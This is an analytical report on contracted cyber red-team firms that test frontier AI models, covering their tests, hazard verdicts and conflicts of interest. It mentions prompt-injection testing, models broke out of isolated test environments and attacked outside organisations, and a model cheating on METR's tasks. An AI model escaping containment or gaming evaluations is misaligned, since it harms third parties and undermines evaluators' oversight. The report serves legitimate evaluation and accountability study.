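# Independence and incentives of contracted red-team firms that assess the cyber risk of frontier AI models

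## What contracted cyber testers do and who they are

Contracted cyber testers are outside security firms that AI developers pay to find out how much a new model could help someone attack computer systems. The firm gives the model a series of hacking tasks, usually in the days or weeks before release, and counts how many it completes. The firm often also writes a hazard judgment, a conclusion about how dangerous the model's cyber abilities are and in whose hands. The developer reports the work in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its safety tests. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a section on tests by Irregular, an Israeli firm. Almost no readers can rerun the tests, so they have to decide how much to trust a firm that works for the developer on terms the developer has agreed to.

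### Thresholds and what they trigger

A model that can find flaws in software can help both the people who fix them and attackers who exploit them. Developers want to measure this ability before they release a model, and their own safety frameworks require them to. These frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure. The developer's staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

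OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at "Critical" could open new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. Outside testers supply evidence for this process but have no vote in it.

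A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, as High in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Two months later it placed Astra at Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

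Because of the change, OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them, monitored every internal run in which the model used tools, and paused work that did not comply. It also held back part of the product, announcing before the launch that a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first, with wider defensive use to follow. A finding about cyber ability can therefore slow a developer's research and limit what it can sell.

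### How the tests work

Much cyber testing uses capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tasks in which the attacker must find a hidden piece of text. ExploitGym, an academic collection that OpenAI ran on Astra, has 869 of them. For each task, the model receives a program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must use these to build a working attack on a remote machine and retrieve a flag that the machine newly generates. Partial progress earns no credit, and a second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

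Exercises in this format are easy to score because the model either has the flag or does not, but what the score means is less clear. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to ask whether a given exercise tests real attacking ability or merely puzzle-solving. OpenAI retired its in-house capture-the-flag set because recent models had saturated it, scoring so high that the set no longer distinguished between them. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

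A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. Testers use it to check whether a model can sustain a long operation. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside a government department, uses a range named "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. According to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten.

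Irregular's own tests run from short exercises to attacks on real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm describes three suites:

- Atomic Challenges are narrow tasks in network attack, in finding and exploiting flaws, and in evading detection. Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once.
- CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from failed steps. Astra succeeded at least once in nine.
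- FrontierCyber sets the model against software and hardware that anyone can buy. Nobody has planted a flaw, and nobody knows in advance that a way in exists. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any of the seven in the hardest class.

FrontierCyber comes closest to what a real attacker would face, but it is not an exact match. In the browser challenge that Irregular describes, for example, the firm had turned off the content sandbox, a layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

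In a typical Irregular test, according to The Indian Express, the firm tells a model that it is in a safe environment and instructs it to carry out a cyberattack, doing whatever the goal requires. Sometimes the goal is impossible, and the firm scores the techniques the model tries. A test takes days or weeks, after which Irregular recommends safeguards to the developer. The machines used often have no internet access, but this isolation failed in several tests that came to light in the summer of 2026, and models broke into outside organisations.

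Testers often ask for a model with its safeguards off. A commercial model has at least two: training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and separate programs, called classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs. If a protected model fails at an attack, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the capability or the safeguards stopped it. OpenAI says this is why UK AISI ran its cyber-range tests with the cyber classifiers disabled, since the institute wanted to measure the underlying capability. The result describes what someone with a stolen copy, or a user who had bypassed the safeguards, might be able to do, rather than what an ordinary customer will get.

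Even with safeguards off, a score depends on elicitation, the effort and tools a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents to attack a widely used browser. The model needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

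### Evaluation, red-teaming, review and audit

The term "third-party testing" covers several different jobs. Irregular's three suites are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often with its safeguards off. Red-teaming is adversarial testing by experts without a fixed list of tasks. When it targets the safeguards, they have to be on, and the tester looks for phrasings, long conversations or unusual cases that get past them. Someone who reviews a developer's methods may never use the model, and an auditor checks whether the company has followed its own rules or the law.

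The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments into three kinds by the purpose they serve for the developer. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An outsider might rerun a test whose result fell just short of a threshold, examine whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, or check the reasoning that leads from the test results to the conclusion that release is safe. Robustness means testing the same claim with different methods that the outsider chooses. This includes independent capability testing and adversarial testing. Supplementation means providing skills or staff the developer lacks. The Forum says this work is more about building tests for the developer's own use than about checking claims.

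Irregular's work on Astra fits robustness best, because the firm brought its own tasks. It also partly fits supplementation, because OpenAI lists the results among the expert assessments that informed its decision on the threshold. But in describing the work, OpenAI does not mention any confirmation, such as Irregular rerunning OpenAI's benchmarks or examining how OpenAI used the scores to decide on safeguards.

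In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research draws a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Capability evaluations, red-teaming and ordinary security testing generate facts, whereas a review of a developer's risk report analyses evidence that mostly comes from the developer. He thinks the skills differ so much that it isn't obvious any one organisation should do both, and he finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing treat them as one activity. A contracted cyber tester's scores can therefore all be correct even if nobody outside the company has examined how it used them to decide on a release.

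Auditing in the strict sense has barely begun. The Forum's report does not cover it, and laws are only starting to call for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists two legal texts that provide for outside assessors. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories use qualified independent external evaluators for model evaluations, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the specialist organisations that could do this work as a young field, with all of them in the United States and the United Kingdom.

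### The firms and their neighbours

Irregular is the contracted tester that appears most often in the rest of this report. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Its office is in Tel Aviv, and it has roughly 45 employees. CTech, an Israeli business outlet, reported that Irregular raised $80 million in two rounds a few weeks apart. The first was $30 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia, and the second was about $50 million from Sequoia, Redpoint, Swish Ventures and several individual investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are clients. Irregular writes in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that Google DeepMind researchers have also used its platform and that it works with the UK government on vetting models.

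Testing is only part of Irregular's business. The same announcement describes a joint paper with Anthropic on protecting the systems that run models, and a plan to build "the defensive systems that will secure the next generation of AI". The companies whose models Irregular assesses are therefore also natural customers and partners for its other work.

Gray Swan, the other security company with results in the Astra card, instead builds automated red-teaming tools. It tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or file could make Astra act against its user, which is called prompt injection. After running 1,810 attacks on a version with safeguards on, it estimated that an attacker given 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures how easily an outsider can hijack the model, so it is not direct evidence of whether Astra reaches the Critical cyber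 threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit, did the outside testing for biological risk.

Smaller firms build the tests themselves. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would use serious unpublished security flaws. He would have to buy those flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, few organisations can afford to test at the frontier unless a developer or a state pays.

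Government institutes are the main alternative to private firms. UK AISI is publicly funded and publishes evaluations under its own name. In 2024 ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, formed an international network of such institutes, partly to run joint tests. But the institutes are not completely separate from the private firms. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* says that both the UK government and Anthropic use SOLVE, Irregular's scoring framework. Agreement between a government institute and a private firm is weaker evidence when both use the same framework.

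The best-known nonprofit tester is METR, which measures how long a software task a model can complete on its own. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) did the work under a non-disclosure agreement and warned readers not to treat the result as formal oversight that the public can rely on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, credits METR with addressing its dependence on developers' money but not on their permission. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or hires one. A contracted tester depends on the developer for both money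 and permission.

### How much of the testing outsiders do

The best available count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML that traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or a little over two per card. The same outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and in some cases a developer funds the organisation that helps evaluate it. The outside organisations' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

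These figures cover every kind of evaluation, so the share for cyber alone could be higher or lower. The Astra card at least shows a similar pattern. OpenAI ran six automated cyber benchmarks, and its experts supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system. Irregular is the only outside firm with results in that part of the card. However, four of the six benchmarks are public ones that OpenAI ran itself, and whether they count as internal depends on whether tests are classified by who wrote them or who ran them. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of work on real products.

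A more serious limit, which the paper stresses, is that its map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. Philanthropic grants often appear in public records, but a private firm has no general duty to publish its client list or fees. Irregular's funding announcement names its lead investors and mentions "millions in annual revenue", but doesn't break that revenue down by client. Public sources show that Irregular has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether losing either one would barely affect the firm or put it out of business.

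## How test results become a judgment of danger

No agreed rule converts test scores into a judgment of danger. The tester has to make several assumptions to reach one, and published reports often leave some of them out. A contracted tester that wanted to please its client could therefore soften its judgment much more easily than it could change the number of flags the model captured.

### The parts of a hazard judgment

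UK AISI stated most of its assumptions when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's summary, Sol completed the 32-step break-in "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security, meaning no active defences, little monitoring and slow response. It assumed that the model already has access to the network and that someone has directed it to attack. It warned that its simulated networks are smaller and simpler than real ones.

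A judgment of danger has five parts: what the tester observed, the attacker it assumed, the baseline it used, the real targets to which it extended the result, and the word it chose for its conclusion. UK AISI observed seven completed runs in ten, assumed an attacker who already has a way in, and used GPT-5.5 as the baseline. It extended the result only to small, poorly defended networks. It chose the word "capable", which does not indicate how often real attacks would succeed.

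Even reporting a test result involves choosing a measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once (64%), but its average success rate was 26%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The at-least-once figure matters more if an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the average matters more if defenders lock the attacker out after one failure.

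The assumed attacker can be anyone from a beginner to a state intelligence service. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that developers' frameworks mostly concern attackers with little skill. They generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the Forum thinks such groups may be able to do the most harm. A tester's finding that a model gives experts little help therefore doesn't address the attackers most thresholds cover.

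Testers usually judge uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from the model, so the result depends on the baseline. Amazon's threshold, which the Forum quotes, counts only help beyond what "other publicly available research or tools" provide. Testers often compare a new model with its predecessor instead. If every model is slightly better than the last, a tester can truthfully call each increase small even when the total increase has become large.

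To judge from a test how a model would perform against a real target, the tester has to guess what the test left out. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, explains that a real intruder has to hold to a plan over thousands of interactions, remember the layout of the network and recover from dead ends. Models at the time often produced correct individual commands but did these things badly, so a high score on short puzzles was weak evidence that a model could carry out a whole attack.

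Finally, someone has to decide whether the results amount to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, the terms developers use in their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum says these terms are ambiguous, so developers have to use their own judgment and comparisons between companies are harder. The thresholds also describe different things. Anthropic's concerns the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. One of Meta's requires the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, for example by keeping all its software patched. UK AISI's finding about weakly defended networks could therefore be evidence that a model meets Anthropic's threshold, while falling far short of Meta's.

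### One result, two verdicts

Suppose a firm runs a model through ten attack scenarios, and the model completes five. Two analysts accept this count but disagree about what it means.

The first analyst considers a professional criminal group that can already complete four of the ten scenarios with older models and public tools. The test had no defenders, but the analyst assumes that monitoring at real companies would stop nine out of ten attacks that worked in the laboratory. The second analyst considers a novice who could complete none of the scenarios alone. This attacker picks small businesses without monitoring, so the analyst assumes that eight out of ten laboratory successes would also work in practice.

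A rough measure of the added danger is (s − b) × t, where s is the success rate with the model, b is the success rate without it, and t is the share of laboratory successes that carry over to real targets.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed with the model | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Attacker | Professional group | Novice |
| Scenarios completed without the model | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
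| Share that carries over to real targets | 10% | 80% |
| Extra break-ins per 100 attempts | 1 | 40 |
| Verdict | "Limited help to skilled attackers" | "Significant uplift to novices" |

The formula is crude because it ignores how many attackers there are and how much damage each break-in does. One extra break-in at a power company could be worse than forty at small shops. Still, both verdicts can be true of the same model, so the firm could publish either one alone without writing anything false. A reader who sees only "5 of 10" and "limited" cannot work out the assumptions behind them.

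### Irregular's verdicts from o3 to Astra

Irregular has published verdicts on OpenAI's models since 2025, so readers can compare its wording over time.

| Model | Scores | Irregular's conclusion | OpenAI's cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | None in Irregular's post | Not "a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool" | Below High |
| GPT-5 (2025) | None in Irregular's post | Short of "a dependable offensive security tool" | Below High |
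| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 7 of 11 long scenarios; every atomic task | Most relevant to novices and moderately skilled attackers; may remove some bottlenecks | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 19 of 197 on FrontierCyber; 7 of 11 long scenarios; 22 of 22 atomic tasks | Has capabilities "relevant to offensive cyber misuse" | High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 86 of 226 on FrontierCyber; 9 of 10 long scenarios; 20 of 22 atomic tasks | "Could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" | Critical |

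The first two posts rely on descriptions of how the models behaved. Irregular saw o3 and o4-mini do some planning. When given a target's source code, for example, they sometimes built their own copy to practise on. But they also sometimes found information they needed to get further in and then did not use it, and they could not solve the hard challenges. GPT-5 planned better, but Irregular saw it identify the right approach and then fail to follow it, sometimes because it judged the approach unlikely to work. The firm referred readers to OpenAI's system card for the details.

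On the hardest of Irregular's short private tasks, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular acknowledged that these scores came from different models using different supporting tools.

In April 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* judged that the improvement was most relevant to novice and moderately skilled operators, while experts would get help with narrow subtasks. The firm saw limits in operational security, the attacker's ability to stay hidden. It asked readers to treat the results as a measure of "assisted reasoning" and not of the model's performance in real attacks.

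Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* introduced FrontierCyber, the suite of real products with no planted flaws. Sol found a new flaw in a popular database that let someone with a read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced person several days. In another test, Sol found a security fix that developers had merged into a program's source code 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out the flaw from the fix and broke out of the program's sandbox about five hours after the merge. The corrected version reached users four days later.

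Irregular nonetheless called Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. It reasoned that Sol had not crossed a new threshold because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. But the April verdict on GPT-5.5 rested on the two older suites, and FrontierCyber did not come out until late June. The series therefore first presented GPT-5.5's ability to find serious flaws in real products as reassurance about its successor. The April caveat about "assisted reasoning" described the tests fairly but soon seemed too mild as a description of the model.

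The wording grows more serious as the scores rise, which counts against the idea that Irregular simply reassures whoever hires it. But the five conclusions do not form a scale, because they address different questions. A tool that works one time in five is not "dependable", but it could still endanger anyone whose systems it can attack repeatedly. The conclusions about Sol and Astra also no longer specify how skilled the attacker is.

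Irregular cited weak operational security as a limitation in its posts on GPT-5.5 and Sol but did not mention it in its verdict on Astra, although the evidence had not obviously changed. Its closest measure of operational security is a set of tasks in evading detection, on which Sol scored 51% and Astra scored almost the same, 52%. The only limit Irregular states in its verdict on Astra is that the model did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets. Irregular may have decided that stealth matters less once a model can find many serious flaws, but it gives no reason for the omission.

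Comparing scores across posts can also mislead. Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in July and 34 of 226 in September, when Irregular tested it and Astra on the same version of the suite. Astra solved 86 in that test, so the fair comparison is 34 against 86, not the jump from 19 to 86 that a reader would see by comparing the July and September posts. Neither post gives a reason for Sol's improvement.

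### What OpenAI changed in its summaries

OpenAI summarises Irregular's work in its system cards, and many readers will see only that version. The summaries do not differ from Irregular's own accounts in a consistent direction, which suggests that OpenAI is not toning down the findings.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes Irregular's findings more strongly than Irregular's own post does. OpenAI writes that Irregular found "significant uplift" for a novice or moderately skilled operator, while the post says the improvement was "most relevant" to them. OpenAI also gives success rates that the post lacks, including 92% for finding and exploiting flaws and 54% for evasion. It kept Irregular's caveat about operational security but left out Irregular's request to read the results as assisted reasoning. OpenAI does not say whether its own staff or Irregular's drafted the passage.

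OpenAI's summary for Sol is milder than Irregular's account. Irregular called the model slightly stronger than its predecessor, while OpenAI wrote "on-par or slightly stronger". OpenAI also left out Irregular's sentence about capabilities relevant to misuse. OpenAI describes a database flaw that let read-only users change and delete data, while Irregular describes one that let them run commands and take over the database completely. For phones, OpenAI mentions a malicious app that could read other apps' private data, and Irregular adds that the app could modify or delete their files. These appear to be the same flaws, although both companies withheld the details needed to confirm this.

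In its card for Astra, OpenAI reported the scores from Irregular's tests, the serious flaws, and the main limitation, which was the lack of success against fully hardened targets. It omitted Irregular's overall judgment that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems.

OpenAI had little to gain from softening any of these passages. It had already rated GPT-5.5 and Sol as High and Astra as Critical, so a statement from Irregular that the risk was serious would only have supported those ratings. A case in which the tester judged the risk to be more severe than the developer did would reveal more, but this series does not contain one.

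### "High" as a "conservative deployment posture"

Irregular's GPT-5.5 post includes a short "Preparedness note" that describes its client's High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" that "canary thresholds" may trigger. These thresholds are presumably early-warning scores, since Irregular says they indicate a potential to reduce bottlenecks for attackers. The firm adds that its results help put the posture in context.

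Under OpenAI's definition, a model can be rated "High" without having broken into well-defended companies, though a reader might assume otherwise. OpenAI also writes that it is "treating" the model as High, so the rating may be more cautious than the evidence requires.

But Irregular's note fits poorly with what the two companies found. OpenAI defines High as a capability, which a model reaches if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Two paragraphs after its note, Irregular concludes that GPT-5.5 may remove some existing bottlenecks, and it describes how in the same nine words. If that conclusion is right, the model probably meets the definition, and the rating is not especially conservative. OpenAI itself called one of its internal tests "important evidence that GPT-5.5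 has High cybersecurity capability", so Irregular made the rating sound more precautionary than OpenAI did.

The remark about conservatism mostly repeats the client's framing. Irregular could not determine from its tests of GPT-5.5's capabilities whether OpenAI had set the model's rating out of caution, and it offers no other evidence for the claim. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for the note, and the later posts on Sol and Astra contain no equivalent.

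The shared wording in the conclusion is harder to assess. Using the developer's definition makes a tester's findings easier to compare with a threshold, but a reader cannot tell whether Irregular based that description on its own results or started with OpenAI's sentence and added "may" and "some".

### What the verdicts did to the threshold decisions

For most of the series, Irregular's verdict matched OpenAI's rating, but OpenAI did not cite it as a reason for the rating. For example, OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group placed o3 and o4-mini below High after reviewing the results of OpenAI's preparedness evaluations.

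OpenAI gave more detailed grounds for keeping GPT-5.5 below Critical. It relied mainly on VulnLMP, an internal test in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 found credible leads but never built a complete working attack. The model also passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, but OpenAI decided that its weakness at finding new flaws kept it below the threshold. OpenAI presents Irregular's results in a later subsection and draws no conclusion from them about the model's level.

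A table in the card for Sol assigns two tests (a set of capture-the-flag exercises and a benchmark of flaws in web applications) to the High threshold and VulnLMP to the Critical threshold. It lists three more benchmarks as "informational". The table does not include Irregular's suites, and OpenAI names no score on those suites that would move a model up or down a level.

OpenAI changed this with Astra, retiring VulnLMP and the two tests for High and replacing them with new benchmarks and expert-led assessments. It lists Irregular's work among those assessments, so that work became part of the stated basis for the decision just as OpenAI dropped the tests assigned to particular thresholds.

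Irregular's verdict cannot have decided OpenAI's choice of Critical, because taken alone it would have been an argument for High. The first route to Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts did see successes, against a browser and an operating system that the company describes as hardened.

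The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks refer to well-protected targets, with little agreement on which protections count. If Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for systems with every defence switched on, its results could be consistent with OpenAI's. Neither company publishes a definition that would let a reader check.

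### How far security experts disagree

Security experts disagree even when they use a standard form. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The evaluator answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Changing one answer can move a flaw into a different category. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control, with no account and no action by the victim, scores 9.8, or "critical". If the evaluator decides that the attack is complex, the score falls to 8.1, or "high".

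*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and had them rate common types of flaw. Participants answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for the top three types on a well-known list of dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave severity ratings that differed from their first ones.

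A CVSS evaluator assesses one flaw using a written guide, while a tester judging a model has to consider hundreds of results, imagine an attacker and choose a word to describe the danger, all without a standard form. The study did not cover judgments of this kind, but there is little reason to expect them to be more consistent than CVSS scores.

The reports on GPT-5.5, for example, differ on how much the model improved. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on benchmarks run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, but CAISI's experts saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly. Irregular saw a "meaningful increase across most task categories" and compared the model mainly with the newer GPT-5.4. CAISI's older baseline should normally have made the improvement look larger. The two teams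 used different tasks, so both could be right, but a reader who saw only one report would get a different impression depending on which one it was.

Expert judgment also affects the scores, because Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. In the September tests, Astra succeeded on 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. Irregular's figures for Sol show the same reversal, at 15% and 17%. What looks difficult to a human specialist may be easier for a model. Irregular says that it adjusts the difficulty ratings after seeing the results, which should improve them over time, but a model's score on Hard challenges still partly reflects what the firm's experts expected to be difficult.

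### Private tests and saturated tests

Outsiders could check more of this if they could see the tasks, but Irregular keeps them private for a good reason. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and a model that has seen a challenge and its solution may remember the answer, as OpenAI suspects happened with Astra on ExploitBench. Irregular publishes its method and overall results but not its long scenarios, because it says keeping them secret protects their value as a test.

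One firm writes the tasks, rates their difficulty, runs them and interprets the results. Nobody outside the firm can check whether a "hard" scenario resembles a real attack, or whether seven solved scenarios were the seven easiest. On FrontierCyber, a model may fail a task either because it was too weak or because there was nothing to find, so 86 solved out of 226 does not give the success rate on solvable tasks.

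Tests also become less useful as models saturate them. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his firm's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and called those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells continuous testing, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but OpenAI's decision to retire its own saturated tests supports his view.

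Private tests have not stayed difficult for much longer. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular wrote that some recent models had mostly saturated its existing tasks, even the hard ones, but that no model it had tested could solve any of its new scenarios. Those scenarios appear to be the suite it now calls CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the suite's 11 scenarios in April 2026, and Astra solved 9 of 10 in September.

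The short atomic tasks are nearly saturated, and the number each model solved doesn't match Irregular's ranking. GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 at least once. Astra solved 20, yet Irregular called it stronger than Sol on all three suites. This is reasonable, because Astra averaged 100% in two of the three skill areas, so both failures must have been in the third, evasion. But readers need the firm's interpretation to understand why it rated a model that solved fewer tasks as more capable.

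When a test yields no reliable measurement, evaluators have to rely almost entirely on judgment. METR tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete alone, but the model cheated on many of the tasks. After discarding those attempts, METR estimated 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that it did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

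## What independence and conflict of interest mean for a paid tester

Outsiders cannot check most of the assumptions behind a hazard judgment, so their trust in it depends partly on who made it. Developers, testers and critics all want the tester to be independent, but they mean different things by the word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and results, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. A tester that owns no shares and takes no fee could still fail this second definition if it needed the developer's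 permission to publish.

### Four kinds of independence

A cyber tester can be independent of a developer in four respects:

- Money: who pays the tester, and how badly losing the payment would hurt. A firm with one dominant client is more exposed than a firm with ten equal ones, even at the same fee.
- Appointment: who picks the tester, and who can drop it before the next model.
- Method: who chooses the tasks, the tools, the time allowed and the version of the model, and who decides what the results mean.
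- Publication: who decides whether the findings appear, when, and in what words.

Independence in one respect often does little good without independence in others. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they studied, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Those projects differ greatly from cyber tests of frontier models, but a contracted tester is in a similar position. Irregular, for example, writes its own tasks but can run them on an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it.

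The same authors add that an independent evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and to keep testing as new models come out. This matters for assessments of cyber risk because many of them compare a model with its predecessor. A tester that loses access after a harsh report can still publish it, but cannot test the next model to see what has changed.

### Conflict of interest, bias and dishonesty

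Suppose a tester has to estimate what share of a model's laboratory successes would carry over to real companies, and competent experts would put it anywhere from 10% to 80%. If the tester hopes for another contract from the developer, it has a conflict of interest before it gives any estimate. If it unknowingly leans towards 10% because of that hope, its judgment is biased. If it believes the answer is 80% but writes 10%, it is dishonest. If it believes the answer is 60%, uninfluenced by that hope, and writes 60%, it still has a conflict of interest, but the conflict has done no harm.

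Conflicts of interest, bias and dishonesty each take different evidence to establish. Contracts and share registers are enough to show a conflict. Showing bias usually requires comparing many of a tester's verdicts with those of other testers or with what attackers later did. Showing dishonesty requires evidence of what the tester believed at the time. Pointing out a conflict is therefore not an accusation of lying, though the people concerned often take it as one.

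Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and the distinction applies well to paid testers. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside interest influences the audit, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such an influence. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, used to work at OpenAI and sold all her shares in it to minimise any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work. The sale removed a financial interest and gave outsiders one less reason to doubt her independence.

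Personal ties can create a conflict of interest, and they are harder to remove than shareholdings. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of them. These ties are weak evidence about whether METR's reports are wrong. But when a tester's tasks are private and its contract is secret, outsiders have to judge its independence mostly by appearances.

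### Four testers compared

Irregular, METR, UK AISI and Faculty (an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture) get their money from different sources. None of the four is independent of developers in every respect.

| Tester | Money | Appointment | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Fees from the developers it tests | Developer | Own tasks, developer's model | Posts its own reports; contracts not public |
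| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic pays directly | Anthropic | No agreed standard for access | No agreed standard for reporting |
| METR | Donations, plus free use of models | Developer grants access | Own methods, developer's model | Publishes its own assessments |
| UK AISI | Taxpayers | Developer offers the model | Own cyber ranges, developer's model | Publishes under its own name |

### Irregular's clients, investors and other business

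Irregular has several clients. Bloomberg reports that it has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. If each of the four supplied a quarter of its revenue (the real split is not public), losing one would hurt the firm but not close it. Working for rivals also discourages favouritism, since Google would have reason to object if Irregular tested OpenAI's models less strictly. It does less to discourage leniency towards all four, because each would rather release its models on time, and a firm known for delaying releases could lose work from the whole group.

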